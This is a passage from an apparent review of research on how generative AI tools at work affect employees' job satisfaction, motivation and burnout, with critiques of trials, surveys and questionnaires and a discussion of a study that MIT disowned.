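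Customers became friendlier. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the assistant raised the average score, which had been 0.14, by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter. The staff's tone hardly changed, because they had always been polite. The assistant's developer had trained it to favour empathetic replies, which may have calmed people down, and customers who get a quick answer have less reason to get angry. In terms of the job characteristics model, staff got better feedback from the work itself.

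But the researchers measured what customers wrote, not how staff felt when they read it. Although customers were nicer on average, staff also handled about 15% more chats per hour.

The researchers treated resignations as a broad sign of how staff felt about the job. About 25% of workers with less than six months' experience left when they had no assistant. With it, the rate was around 10 percentage points (40%) lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust this result less than their others. They could compare a person's speed before and after the assistant arrived, but a person resigns only once, so here they had to compare different people. If managers gave the assistant to those they expected to stay, it would seem to reduce resignations even if it had no effect. There is some sign of selection, since staff who later got the assistant were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, against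 1.7 for those who never got it.

Even a real drop in resignations could have several causes. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of pay, and the bonuses rewarded speed and solved problems, so the assistant may have kept people by raising their income. The managers warned that the higher bonuses might not last, because companies commonly raise targets when too many people reach them. Workers could also stay because being new at the job had become less frightening, even if they found it no more interesting than before.

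The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how staff worked without it. People who had used it for about three months handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely gained most, and those who mostly hadn't followed them showed no gain. The outages were rare and not random, so these estimates are rough. Liu, Christian and colleagues saw the opposite when they took an AI away from people solving fractions. But the support staff had good reason to keep learning. They talked to the customers themselves, saw which replies worked, and got no suggestions in 30% to 40% of their chats on a normal day.

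### The 71% at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 5,940 support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The rest worked as before. On average, the assistant made chats a little shorter and raised customers' ratings slightly.

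The trial included no questions about how staff felt. Five months later, Alibaba surveyed staff about the assistant and got 834 replies. About 71% of the 191 respondents in the two lowest performance ranks agreed with the statement "The gen AI suggestions make me more motivated to participate in work," as did 61% of the 93 in the top rank. Ni and colleagues do not report the answers of the 550 people in between.

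| Share who agreed that the suggestions… | Two lowest ranks (191 people) | Top rank (93 people) |
|---|---|---|
| help them respond to customers faster | 79% | 77% |
| are helpful to their work | 71% | 62% |
| make them more motivated | 71% | 61% |
| make their work easier | 66% | 67% |
| improve the quality of their service | 67% | 61% |

The survey had no control group because Alibaba had given the assistant to all its support staff the day after the trial ended. The 71% therefore rests only on what some users said about a product their employer had built, in a survey their employer ran, and not on the random assignment. The survey was anonymous, which makes candid answers more likely. But 19% of respondents said they had worked for more than two years, and nobody in the trial could have been in the job that long, so some respondents either had not taken part in the trial or were counting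 earlier jobs.

The wording is also leading. Respondents can agree or disagree that the suggestions made them more motivated, but no statement lets them say that the suggestions made them less motivated. About 11% of the low-ranked group and 12% of the top-ranked group disagreed, which could mean that their motivation stayed the same or fell.

The difference between the ranks, 71% against 61%, could be chance with groups this small, but it fits what happened during the trial. Ni and colleagues divided staff into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.8 points out of 5 and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.3. The best-rated staff used the assistant least. When they did use it, they spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly later in the conversation. The theories of loss would predict that they also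 enjoyed the work less, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

### Enthusiasm with an AI or with a colleague

The largest randomized comparison of how workers feel with and without AI took place at Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Organization Science*) reports on 791 of the company's professionals, who each spent a working day in 2024 on a real product problem from their own part of the business. Managers would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a colleague from another department, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4.

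Everyone rated their feelings from 1 to 7 before and after the task. The positive score combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative score combined anxiety, frustration and distress. The table shows the difference between each group's change and that of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations (SDs).

| Way of working | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
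| With a colleague | +0.27 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Alone with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| With a colleague and AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People who worked alone with AI felt at least as good as people who worked with a colleague. The gap between 0.46 and 0.27 could be chance, so the data do not show that working with AI feels better than working with a colleague. The drop in negative feelings is less certain than the rise in positive ones, and for teams with AI the drop is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for experience, seniority and other differences.

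These scores are closer to a one-day version of work engagement than to intrinsic motivation, since nobody asked participants whether the problem itself was interesting. Professionals with AI were less confident, however. They were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to be among the top 10%, even though expert judges rated the AI-assisted proposals higher. Many of them had kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences, so they may have found it hard to judge a text they had only partly written. Or they may have assumed that a proposal that came so easily couldn't be very good. Lee, Yin and colleagues found a similar combination in their online experiment, in which passive users had more fun but felt less capable.

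Two features of the day may have inflated the emotional gain. The participants had enrolled in a company programme to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed, even though nobody told them that other groups existed. Those with AI also had an extra hour of training, led by one of the researchers, whose interest in the subject probably increased theirs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that they measured immediate reactions, not the relationships that form in a team over months. They also point out that some friction between colleagues is useful, so less frustration is not always a good sign.

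### Email, medical notes and exhaustion

While the Procter & Gamble trial lasted one day, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarize emails and meetings and draft text in programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The team used logs of when workers read email, attended meetings and edited documents, and did not survey them about their feelings.

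In the latest version of the paper, people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside regular hours. A May 2025 version gives two other estimates of the time saved on email. People who were offered Copilot, including those who rarely opened it, saved an average of 1.3 of their 11.7 weekly hours. If the whole saving came from people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, they saved 3.6 hours a week each. The second estimate is probably too high, because someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks must have saved some time too.

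Less email and fewer working evenings are probably good for people, though the logs can't show whether they felt better. The logs do show something about how people used the time they saved, which matters for the theory of the "achievement swap", in which automation frees people for more demanding work. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the mix of tasks. Regular users grouped their email into fewer sessions and gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but after six months they were not writing significantly more documents or spending less time in meetings.

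That doesn't refute the theory. Logs from Microsoft's programs don't capture time spent thinking or talking to a colleague in person, and they record that a document exists but not whether it was more ambitious than the last one. Only about 12% of a typical participant's team had Copilot, and people can rarely rearrange their duties when most of their colleagues work as before. If our manager saved two hours of email a week, she could use them to prepare better for her reviews without anyone else's permission, but she couldn't hand her budget reports to a colleague and take on more coaching unless her department reorganized.

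Doctors write up each consultation, often in the evening, and many blame these notes for their exhaustion. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Many clinics buy scribes to reduce burnout, so it is a main outcome in some of the trials, and researchers measure it with established questionnaires.

Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, gave an AI scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners over 24 weeks. All of them eventually got it, but they started in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Scores for exhaustion and detachment fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment, which includes finding one's work meaningful, rose slightly, but the increase could be due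 to chance.

In another trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes or none for two months. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by about a tenth, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors with either scribe scored somewhat better on burnout, a result the researchers treated as preliminary. If the second scribe did reduce burnout without saving much time, it may have made consultations easier, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at her patient. Or doctors may have felt better cared for because they knew they had been given help.

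Afshar and colleagues' results suggest that removing a chore can leave people less tired without making the rest of the job more worthwhile. For example, a doctor who finishes her notes at nine at night instead of ten gains an hour for sleep or family, but her patients and her reasons for treating them stay the same.

### The paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, the best-known evidence that AI lowers job satisfaction was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. It described a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool for inventing materials to more than a thousand scientists in random order. According to the paper, the scientists discovered far more materials, but most became less satisfied because the AI had taken over the creative part of their work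 and left them to test its ideas.

The paper seemed to settle several arguments. It was the only study to combine random assignment, a long period, highly skilled people working in their own jobs, and a question about satisfaction. Its result also matched what theories of loss predict. Newspapers reported it, and leading economists praised it.

In early 2025, a computer scientist who knew the materials field raised doubts about Toner-Rodgers's paper, and MIT began an internal review. On May 16, 2025, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the public server where he had posted it, and said he was no longer at MIT. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy law.

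None of the paper's figures, including those on satisfaction, are evidence. They still circulate in articles and presentations from before the statement, and in later ones that copied them. Dillon and colleagues listed the paper among the few studies of generative AI in real workplaces in a version of their article dated ten days before MIT's announcement. They had no reason to leave it out then. The claim that most scientists enjoyed their work less after getting AI may come from Toner-Rodgers, so it is worth checking the source.

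His claimed findings may still be true. Hosanagar and Ahn, and Carson and colleagues, found hints of similar losses, but among students writing stories and people remembering past projects. The trials in companies and clinics described here tested tools for support chats, email, notes and one day of product design. None tested what happens to skilled people over months when AI does the part of the job they trained for.

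### Tedious tasks and free choice

In the company and clinic trials, customers became friendlier, professionals more enthusiastic and doctors less exhausted, while many online experimenters found losses of ownership, self-efficacy and meaning. Part of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. At Procter & Gamble, AI raised positive feelings by 0.46 SD, almost the same as the gain in enjoyment that Noy and Zhang measured online. The two measures aren't identical, but AI made work more pleasant in both settings.

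But none of the company trials asked about psychological ownership or the meaning of a particular task, and none gave people an unaided task at the end. The outages in the support chats came closest to such a test. The trials could therefore have missed losses in these areas, so their favourable results contradict the unfavourable ones from online experiments less than they seem to.

The company trials also studied different work from the online experiments. Companies bought AI for tasks that many people dislike, such as sorting email, writing up consultations and repeatedly explaining how to reset a password. Support staff are unlikely to feel they have lost authorship when software suggests a routine reply. Online experiments more often used tasks with room for self-expression, such as writing stories, slogans and essays. The company trials therefore mostly tested AI on the kind of work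 where theories of gain predict that it will help.

Employees could also ignore the AI, unlike the passive group in the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues. The support staff studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. At Alibaba, 18% of those with the assistant never used it, and about 10% of the office workers never opened Copilot. People who can ignore a tool will tend to keep the parts of the work they like and use the tool when it suits them.

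Alibaba staff, who could choose when to follow the assistant, seem to have used it more to cope with pressure and difficulty than to escape boredom. When the company asked when they tended to follow it, 67% chose busy periods and 52% chose complex cases that required them to study a customer's history. Only 28% chose simple cases, and 9% chose quiet periods. Using AI this way may reduce stress now, but in a different job the complex cases might have been the ones worth doing.

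### Novelty effects

A novelty effect is a change in how people feel or behave because something is new, which fades as they get used to it. It is a particular risk in short trials. The Procter & Gamble professionals had their chatbot for one day. The differences in Noy and Zhang's experiment had disappeared by the first follow-up two weeks later, though by then everyone was back at their usual work.

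Usage logs give a rough idea of how quickly novelty wears off, and the results are mixed. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, 55% of workers with Copilot used it in the first weeks, when some firms also offered training. In the last two months, about 37% used it in any given week. In both customer-support studies, use grew over time. Staff who had been sceptical at first followed more of the assistant's suggestions after a few months. One likely reason for the difference is that the support assistant showed suggestions during every chat, whereas the office workers had to remember to open Copilot and think of something to ask it.

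People go on using email for decades without feeling excited about it. A tool that has become a habit could likewise save a worker an evening's work each week, even after her enthusiasm has faded. The benefit would show up in her burnout score but not in her rating of excitement.

If the 0.46 SD gain in positive feelings at Procter & Gamble halved every month, it would be about 0.06 SD after three months. Researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, far more than any of these trials had. A company that surveyed a few hundred employees at that point would probably miss it.

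Harms could be novelty effects too. People who feel clumsy or dispensable when a machine first does their work well may get over it, just as they may get over the excitement. The best way to find out is to ask people with and without AI the same questions every month. Afshar and colleagues questioned their practitioners repeatedly, but they had no comparison group once the last group had started using the scribe. The Alibaba trial lost its comparison group after four weeks, and the same will happen in most companies, because managers who think a tool works rarely want to withhold it from half of their staff.

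### People who leave

A survey of employees reaches only people who still work at the company. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 1,000 support staff, and half of them like working with it. Over the next five months, 50 of those who like it and 200 of those who don't resign. The company then surveys the remaining 750 and finds that 450, or 60%, like the assistant. Satisfaction seems to have risen from 50% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind.

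The numbers are invented, but turnover on that scale is realistic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-center staff leave every year. At a steady rate, about a third of any group would leave within five months, which is how long Alibaba waited before its survey. Ni and colleagues do not report how many people had left by then or how many did not respond. Even if all the respondents had come from the half of the trial with the assistant, they would make up only 29% of that half.

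Departures can also make AI look worse than it is. If the support assistant did reduce resignations among new staff, it kept some people who would otherwise have quit, and they were probably less happy than average. A survey of the remaining staff would then find more discontented people in the group that had the assistant. A researcher could correct for this by following everyone from their first day and asking those who resign about the tool as they leave.

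Resignations therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. Quitting has consequences for the worker, so it is harder to fake than agreement with a statement about motivation, and companies already record it. Resignations are also one of the few measures that would show the harm in Gans's model, where workers who feel less needed want higher pay to stay. None of the randomized trials reported resignations as a main result. The only estimate comes from the rollout in which managers chose who got the assistant.

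In most of these trials, the AI made suggestions and a person decided what to send, sign or submit. An AI agent of late 2026 could handle most support chats from start to finish and pass on only the customers it had failed to satisfy. Staff would lose the easy conversations with grateful customers, so the customers they spoke to could be less friendly on average even if customers as a whole were better served. Staff would also have fewer ordinary cases to practise on, and that practice probably kept them good at the job when the assistant broke down. To learn how its staff would feel about such a system, a company would have to randomly assign workers to agents or suggestions, keep both groups going for at least several months, and ask people about confidence and ownership as well as speed.

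## Surveys of employees: national samples, panels and questionnaires

Most employers will never run a randomized trial, and those that do learn mainly about their own staff and one tool. To learn how people in other jobs feel, researchers need surveys, which can cover a whole country and include questions about the job as a whole.

Survey researchers don't decide who gets AI. If a manager reports that she uses a chatbot and likes her job, the chatbot may have improved the job. Or she may already have had a good job, one that involves a lot of writing and therefore suits a chatbot. Surveys disagree partly because researchers differ in how well they can tell these explanations apart.

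### National samples in Finland and Germany

Bryson and colleagues used a 2023 Statistics Finland survey of 5,742 people, representative of all Finnish wage earners, with a response rate of 71%. The question about AI covered chatbots, machine translation, speech recognition, machine vision and data analysis, so a translator using ChatGPT and a factory inspector using a smart camera both counted as users.

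Only about 9% of employees used AI in their own work. Another 19% said their workplace used it but they didn't, and 71% said their workplace didn't use it. The table compares the first two groups with the third, in standard deviations (SDs).

| What the researchers adjusted for | Satisfaction: AI users | Satisfaction: non-users in workplaces with AI | Engagement: AI users | Engagement: non-users in workplaces with AI |
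|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Occupation, education, health, industry and other background | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| The same, plus support at work and chances to develop | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Before any adjustment, people who never used AI were also happier if their workplace used it. AI was not doing their work, so the more likely reason is that good workplaces and good jobs get AI first. This is selection, where people who use AI differ from people who don't in ways that affect the outcome.

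Differences in who uses AI can produce a large gap in engagement between users and non-users, even if AI has no effect. Suppose a company has 50 people in interesting jobs, who rate their engagement at 5 out of 6, and 50 in dull jobs, who rate it at 3. AI changes nobody's rating, but 40 of the people in interesting jobs use it and only 10 of the others do. The users average (40 × 5 + 10 × 3) / 50 = 4.6, and the non-users average 3.4. A researcher who compared the two groups would attribute the 1.2-point difference to AI, while one who compared people within each kind of job would find no difference.

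The table's second row adjusts for background in order to compare people in similar jobs. This adjustment removed about half of the engagement gap and most of the satisfaction gap. The remaining engagement gap, 0.12 SD, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining satisfaction gap could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from −0.04 to +0.17 SD. That range includes the engagement estimate, so the survey doesn't show that AI use is related to engagement but unrelated to satisfaction.

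The last row is harder to interpret. Once Bryson and colleagues also adjusted for supervisors' support, relations with colleagues and chances to develop, AI users were no more engaged than other workers. Supportive employers may adopt AI sooner, in which case AI did not cause the higher engagement. Or AI may make people more engaged by giving them new things to learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real benefit. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

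One group, the 99 people who said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work, stayed more engaged after every adjustment. Their engagement was 0.36 SD higher after adjustment for background and 0.19 SD higher after adjustment for support. This group probably includes specialists who chose to work with AI because it interests them, and a survey can't fully adjust for that interest.

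Giuntella, Stella and King studied two decades of data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that follows the same people over time. According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, they compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, based on the tasks each occupation involves. They found no significant effect on job satisfaction, life satisfaction or mental health. People in more exposed occupations reported slightly better physical health and worked somewhat shorter hours without losing income.

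When the researchers used workers' own reports of exposure instead, they found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction. A score based on tasks treats everyone in an occupation alike, so a worker who uses a chatbot gets the same exposure score as a colleague who has never opened one, which tends to hide real effects. Self-reports could exaggerate the harm if workers who are already unhappy are quicker to notice AI around them. The German sample also left out younger workers, who will probably use AI most.

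Evidence on robots is less reassuring. A 2024 study of 20 European countries by Nikolova and two colleagues found that workers' sense of meaning and autonomy fell in industries that installed more robots. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), the study linked the average increase in robots between 2005 and 2020, 389%, to a 3.5% drop in meaning. Robots have mostly changed factory work, so the result may not apply to offices.

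The kind of AI also seems to matter. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, an analysis of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, counted systems that allocate work and track staff as exposure to AI. Exposure was weakly associated with lower life satisfaction and financial security, the same direction as Holm and Lorenz's finding about AI that gives orders. A survey that groups such systems with writing assistants could find an average effect near zero even if one kind helped workers and the other harmed them.

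### Employer reviews and the inverted U

Several researchers have found that job satisfaction is highest at moderate levels of AI, a pattern known as an inverted U. Most of them analysed reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers. Bryson and colleagues describe two of these studies. Chiong and Xie (2024) analysed millions of reviews written after ChatGPT's launch and found that satisfaction improved most in occupations with moderate exposure to AI, especially satisfaction with pay and changes in tasks. Schulz and colleagues (2025) measured AI adoption by company and found that satisfaction rose at first, then fell when adoption became intensive. The fall began later in companies that did a lot of research.

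The theories of gain and loss can both be right in such a pattern. When AI puts our manager's reviews into the company template, it saves her a chore. When it also drafts them, it takes over part of a task she took some pride in. If it then summarizes each person's year and recommends their rating, little is left that needs her. Each step saves her time, but the later ones take away work she valued, and she may also start to worry about her job.

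However, the reviews are weak evidence for this explanation. People choose whether to write one, and may be more likely to when they are delighted, angry or about to leave. Researchers also usually infer reviewers' exposure to AI from their occupation or company instead of asking whether they used it. Occupations with high exposure differ from others in many ways. If software companies cut jobs in the same months that their staff started using AI, for example, satisfaction would fall in high-exposure occupations for reasons that had little to do with the tools.

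A survey from China found the same pattern and linked the decline to fears of job loss and outdated skills, especially among less-skilled workers. But it measured AI by region, and its data end in 2018, years before ChatGPT.

The Finnish data allow a more direct check because AI users reported how essential AI was to their work. Users who said AI wasn't essential at all were 0.17 SD more satisfied than non-users, the two middle groups were about as satisfied as non-users, and those who relied on AI most were 0.16 SD more satisfied. This is the opposite of an inverted U, but the groups at the two ends were small and most of these differences could be due to chance. It may also be that few Finns in 2023 used AI enough to have passed the peak.

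Even if the inverted U is real, it can't be used to determine how much AI is too much, because an occupation's exposure changes as AI improves. An occupation with moderate exposure in 2023, when a chatbot could draft its documents, may have high exposure now that an agent can gather the records, write the documents and send them. Its workers could therefore be past the peak without having changed jobs.

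### Employer strategy in the Gallup panel

The largest survey of this kind followed more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used data from a panel run by the polling company Gallup. The share of employees who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to 27% over that period. To examine whether the link between AI use and well-being depends on the employer, Makridis used a question about whether the organization had "communicated a clear plan or strategy" for bringing AI into its work.

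The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between frequent AI users and people who used AI once a year at most. The first row gives the gap among people who said their employer had no clear strategy. The second gives the change in that gap among those who said their employer had one, and the third is the sum of the two.

| | Engagement | Burnout | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use, no clear strategy | −0.014 | +0.115 | −0.054 |
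| Change with a clear strategy | +0.213 | −0.074 | +0.144 |
| Frequent use, clear strategy | +0.199 | +0.041 | +0.090 |

Without a clear strategy, frequent users were about as engaged as people who hardly used AI, but more burned out. With one, they were clearly more engaged and somewhat more satisfied. According to the paper's abstract, a clear strategy tends to reverse the relationship between AI use and both engagement and burnout. For burnout, however, the gap was smaller with a strategy, but frequent users were still more burned out.

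Employees who reported a clear strategy were also less burned out, by 0.094 SD, whether or not they used AI. A frequent user at a company with a strategy was therefore slightly less burned out than someone who hardly used AI at a company without one (0.115 − 0.074 − 0.094 = −0.053). Because these two employees differ in their employer as well as their AI use, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

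These figures compare different people, so selection could explain them. Ambitious employees may use AI more, choose better employers and be more engaged anyway. Makridis therefore also compared the same people at different times. If a manager hardly used AI in 2024 and used it every day in 2025, this method measures how her engagement changed between the two years. Her personality and education stayed the same, so they can't explain the change.

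The link became much weaker. A clear strategy now added 0.064 SD to frequent users' engagement, less than a third of the earlier figure. The total difference between frequent and rare use was 0.075 SD. For burnout and job satisfaction, the effect of a strategy could be due to chance. Much of the pattern in the table therefore seems to come from differences between people and workplaces.

What remains may not be due to AI either. Gallup defines engagement differently from researchers who measure energy, dedication and absorption. Makridis's main score averages responses to four statements, including "At work, my opinions seem to count" and one about having someone who encourages the respondent's development. These statements largely describe good management. Suppose our manager gets a new boss who explains the company's AI plans, encourages her to try the tools and asks what she thinks. Her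 AI use, her answer about strategy and her engagement score would all rise because of the new boss.

Makridis also studied people who had changed employers, since a new job brings new managers. With no direct record of job changes, he inferred one when someone's stated time with their employer dropped by more than a year. Among these people, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 SD higher burnout, and a clear strategy offset 0.234 SD of that. With under 4,000 observations, the offset could be chance. People also leave jobs for reasons that affect how they feel in the next one.

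A clear AI strategy might help by making sure workers are properly equipped. When the same people were compared over time, frequent users at companies without a clear strategy scored 0.093 SD lower on feeling that they had the materials and equipment they needed. A clear strategy was associated with a change of +0.150, which more than offset this. People who use AI without a plan may have free accounts and no training, and may find it tiring not to know what they are allowed to paste into a chatbot. Buying the right licences and writing a page of rules would solve that problem more cheaply than changing the culture.

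Trust in leadership was strongly linked to how employees felt, but much less to how they felt about AI. Employees whose trust was 1 SD higher were 0.66 SD more engaged and 0.41 SD less burned out. In comparisons of the same person over time, the link between trust and engagement was only slightly stronger among frequent AI users than among others, and most estimates of this difference could be due to chance. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains from AI, however. Among all AI users, 37% of those with high trust used it to learn new things, against 28% of those with low trust, while about the same share of both groups used it to automate basic tasks.

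The question about strategy probably measures employees' impressions rather than whether their company has a strategy. Two people at the same company could answer differently because only one has heard of the plan, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have heard. Employees who had recently received useful feedback were also more likely to report a clear strategy. Makridis concludes that people judge the strategy from how their managers behave day to day. If so, a company that published a strategy without changing how its managers behave might see little benefit.

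Makridis works for Gallup and several universities, and Gallup sells advice on employee engagement and AI adoption. His conclusion that managers are essential to the benefits of AI suits that business. But the paper reports the weaker estimates alongside the stronger ones, so readers can compare them. The estimates based on following the same person over time are more reliable.

### Questionnaires that link AI use to meaningful work

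Psychologists have run many smaller surveys, and in most of them, people who use AI more find their work more meaningful and engaging. Three typical surveys from 2026 each had three rounds, two weeks apart.

| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 516 knowledge workers in China | People who worked more closely with AI reported more meaningful work and higher engagement |
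| Zhang and colleagues | 360 employees in knowledge-intensive industries | AI use went with more meaning and engagement, and through them with well-being |
| Ji and Wu | 332 accounting and finance employees | AI use went with more meaningful work, especially in less complex jobs |

The pattern in the last row fits the theories of gain. Ji and Wu (2026), in *From threat to strength*, argue that AI takes over repetitive work in simple jobs, while people in complex jobs already find their work meaningful and may see AI as intruding on their professional judgement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, found a benefit only among people for whom AI played at least an average part in decisions and problem-solving. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people felt less ownership when AI did more of the thinking,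 but the questionnaire can't show who made the final decision.

These studies have a selection problem. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who already used AI regularly, most of whom used it for three to five hours a day. Sun, Hu and Su (2026), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, used snowball sampling, in which people pass the questionnaire on to others they know. Their participants' average scores for collaboration with AI, meaningful work, creative confidence and engagement were all between 4.20 and 4.29 out of 5. People who had tried AI and disliked it, or who disliked their jobs, seem to have been rare in that sample.

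Another problem is common-method bias, a false or exaggerated link that appears because one person reports both the cause and the effect in the same way. Our manager may tick "agree" on most questionnaires, so she agrees that AI takes part in her decisions, that her work is fulfilling and that she feels full of energy. A colleague who rarely gives anything above a 3 rates all of these lower, although the two use AI equally often and like their jobs equally well. Across hundreds of such people, AI use and engagement will appear to rise together.

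If a third of the variation in each of two scores came from people's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the remaining variation in one score were unrelated to that in the other, the scores would have a correlation of 0.33. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between collaboration with AI and meaningful work, and of 0.43 between collaboration and engagement. This tendency may account for much less than a third of the variation in their data, but it could produce most of a correlation of this size.

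Researchers usually test for this problem. Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Ji and Wu, checked whether a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation in all the answers. It explained 36% in the first and 27% in the second, so both passed. But in the simple case above, answering habits that explained a third of the variation would produce a correlation of 0.33, and the study would still pass. Zhang and colleagues call the test rough and added a stricter check, which also found little bias.

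No such test can correct for questions that overlap in content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI use improves well-being because it makes work more meaningful. They measured meaning with statements such as "The work I do in this job is very important to me", and well-being with statements such as "My work is very interesting". People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other whatever software they use, so part of the result is that people who value their work also like it.

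Splitting the questionnaire into three rounds probably keeps a manager's mood on one day from affecting her answers two weeks later, but it doesn't remove a lasting tendency to tick "agree". The researchers also asked about each outcome only once. To learn whether AI had made work more meaningful, they would have needed to ask how meaningful it was before employees started using AI.

The results reported by Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent. In their main regression, people with more creative self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ideas, are more engaged, but another of their models shows a strong link in the opposite direction (−0.46). Sun and colleagues treat both results as support for the same hypothesis.

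### Repeating the same questions a month later

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 Chinese employees who used AI at work and asked them the same questions a month later, so they could test whether people who used more AI at the start became less motivated or more burned out than their earlier answers would predict.

Workers whose AI use was one standard deviation (SD) above average scored about 0.11 SD lower on intrinsic motivation a month later than their earlier answers predicted, and 0.11 SD higher on burnout. AI use explained only about 1% of the variation in later burnout beyond what earlier burnout and the other measures explained. The simple correlation between AI use and later motivation was only −0.07, which could be due to chance, so the link with motivation depends on the statistical adjustments.

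The result contradicts the more favourable questionnaires. The way Wang and Li measured AI use doesn't seem to be the reason, because one of their statements, "I use AI to accomplish most of my job functions", was nearly the same as one Ji and Wu used. The studies measured different outcomes, and people can find their work more meaningful and less interesting at the same time. The most important difference is probably that Wang and Li adjusted for how people had felt a month earlier, which removes much of the effect of each person's usual way of answering.

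AI use was more closely related to some parts of burnout than others. It was most strongly linked to people's doubts about their effectiveness at work (0.30) and less strongly to cynicism (0.12), while its link with emotional exhaustion could be due to chance. The finding on self-doubt resembles Lee, Yin and colleagues' experiment, in which people who pasted in AI text lost confidence. The results are also compatible with the trials of AI scribes, in which doctors became less exhausted. AI may make people less tired and less sure of themselves at the same time, which an overall burnout score would hide.

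Wang and Li also found signs that burnout leads people to use more AI (reverse causation). People who were more burned out in the first round used more AI in the second. For example, our manager might be exhausted in March and start pasting her notes into a chatbot. If she were surveyed in April, she would report both heavy AI use and burnout, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused the burnout. This finding is less certain than the one in the other direction, because when Wang and Li analysed the data another way, the link was half as strong and could be due to chance.

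Reverse causation can also make AI look better than it is. Energetic employees often volunteer to test new tools, which could explain some of the engagement gap between AI users and other employees in Finland and in the questionnaires from China.

Surveying employees twice doesn't rule out every other explanation. A company preparing to cut staff might push everyone to use AI in the first month and announce the cuts in the second. Its employees would report heavy AI use and then burnout, but the cuts would have caused the burnout. Wang and Li also relied on volunteers from a few Chinese provinces, and one month is too short to show whether a small decline continues or stops.

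Researchers could reduce several of these problems by measuring AI use with software logs, as Dillon and colleagues did, and asking people about their feelings every month. Answering habits could not then create a link between AI use and feelings, because people would report only their feelings. Logs would also help measure the use of agents. Most surveys ask how often people use AI, but someone who starts an agent each morning and approves its work in the afternoon may hand over far more of her job than someone who asks a chatbot thirty questions a day.

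### Fear of replacement

Gans's theory concerns people who feel replaceable, whether or not they use AI, and some surveys have asked about this feeling. SmarterArticles describes a survey of employees in information and communication technology, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* on November 24, 2026. People who thought AI would probably displace them were more burned out, which the researchers attribute to "defensive workaholism". The term seems to mean overworking to protect one's job. The link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful.

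This last result fits Gans's model, though employers might expect the opposite, since they often rely on meaningful work to protect people from stress. But employees reported both their fears and their burnout themselves, and exhausted people may well see more threats. The researchers surveyed people twice, which helps only if they adjusted for earlier burnout.

In Finland, fear of being replaced predicted job satisfaction better than AI use did. AI users who expected technology to replace their work in the near future were 0.34 SD less satisfied than users who didn't. In workplaces without AI, the same gap was 0.21 SD. AI users were also more likely to expect this (15.5%, against 5.4% of people in workplaces without AI). If AI lowers satisfaction by making people feel threatened, comparing only users with non-users would miss most of the effect, since many people who feel threatened don't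 use AI.

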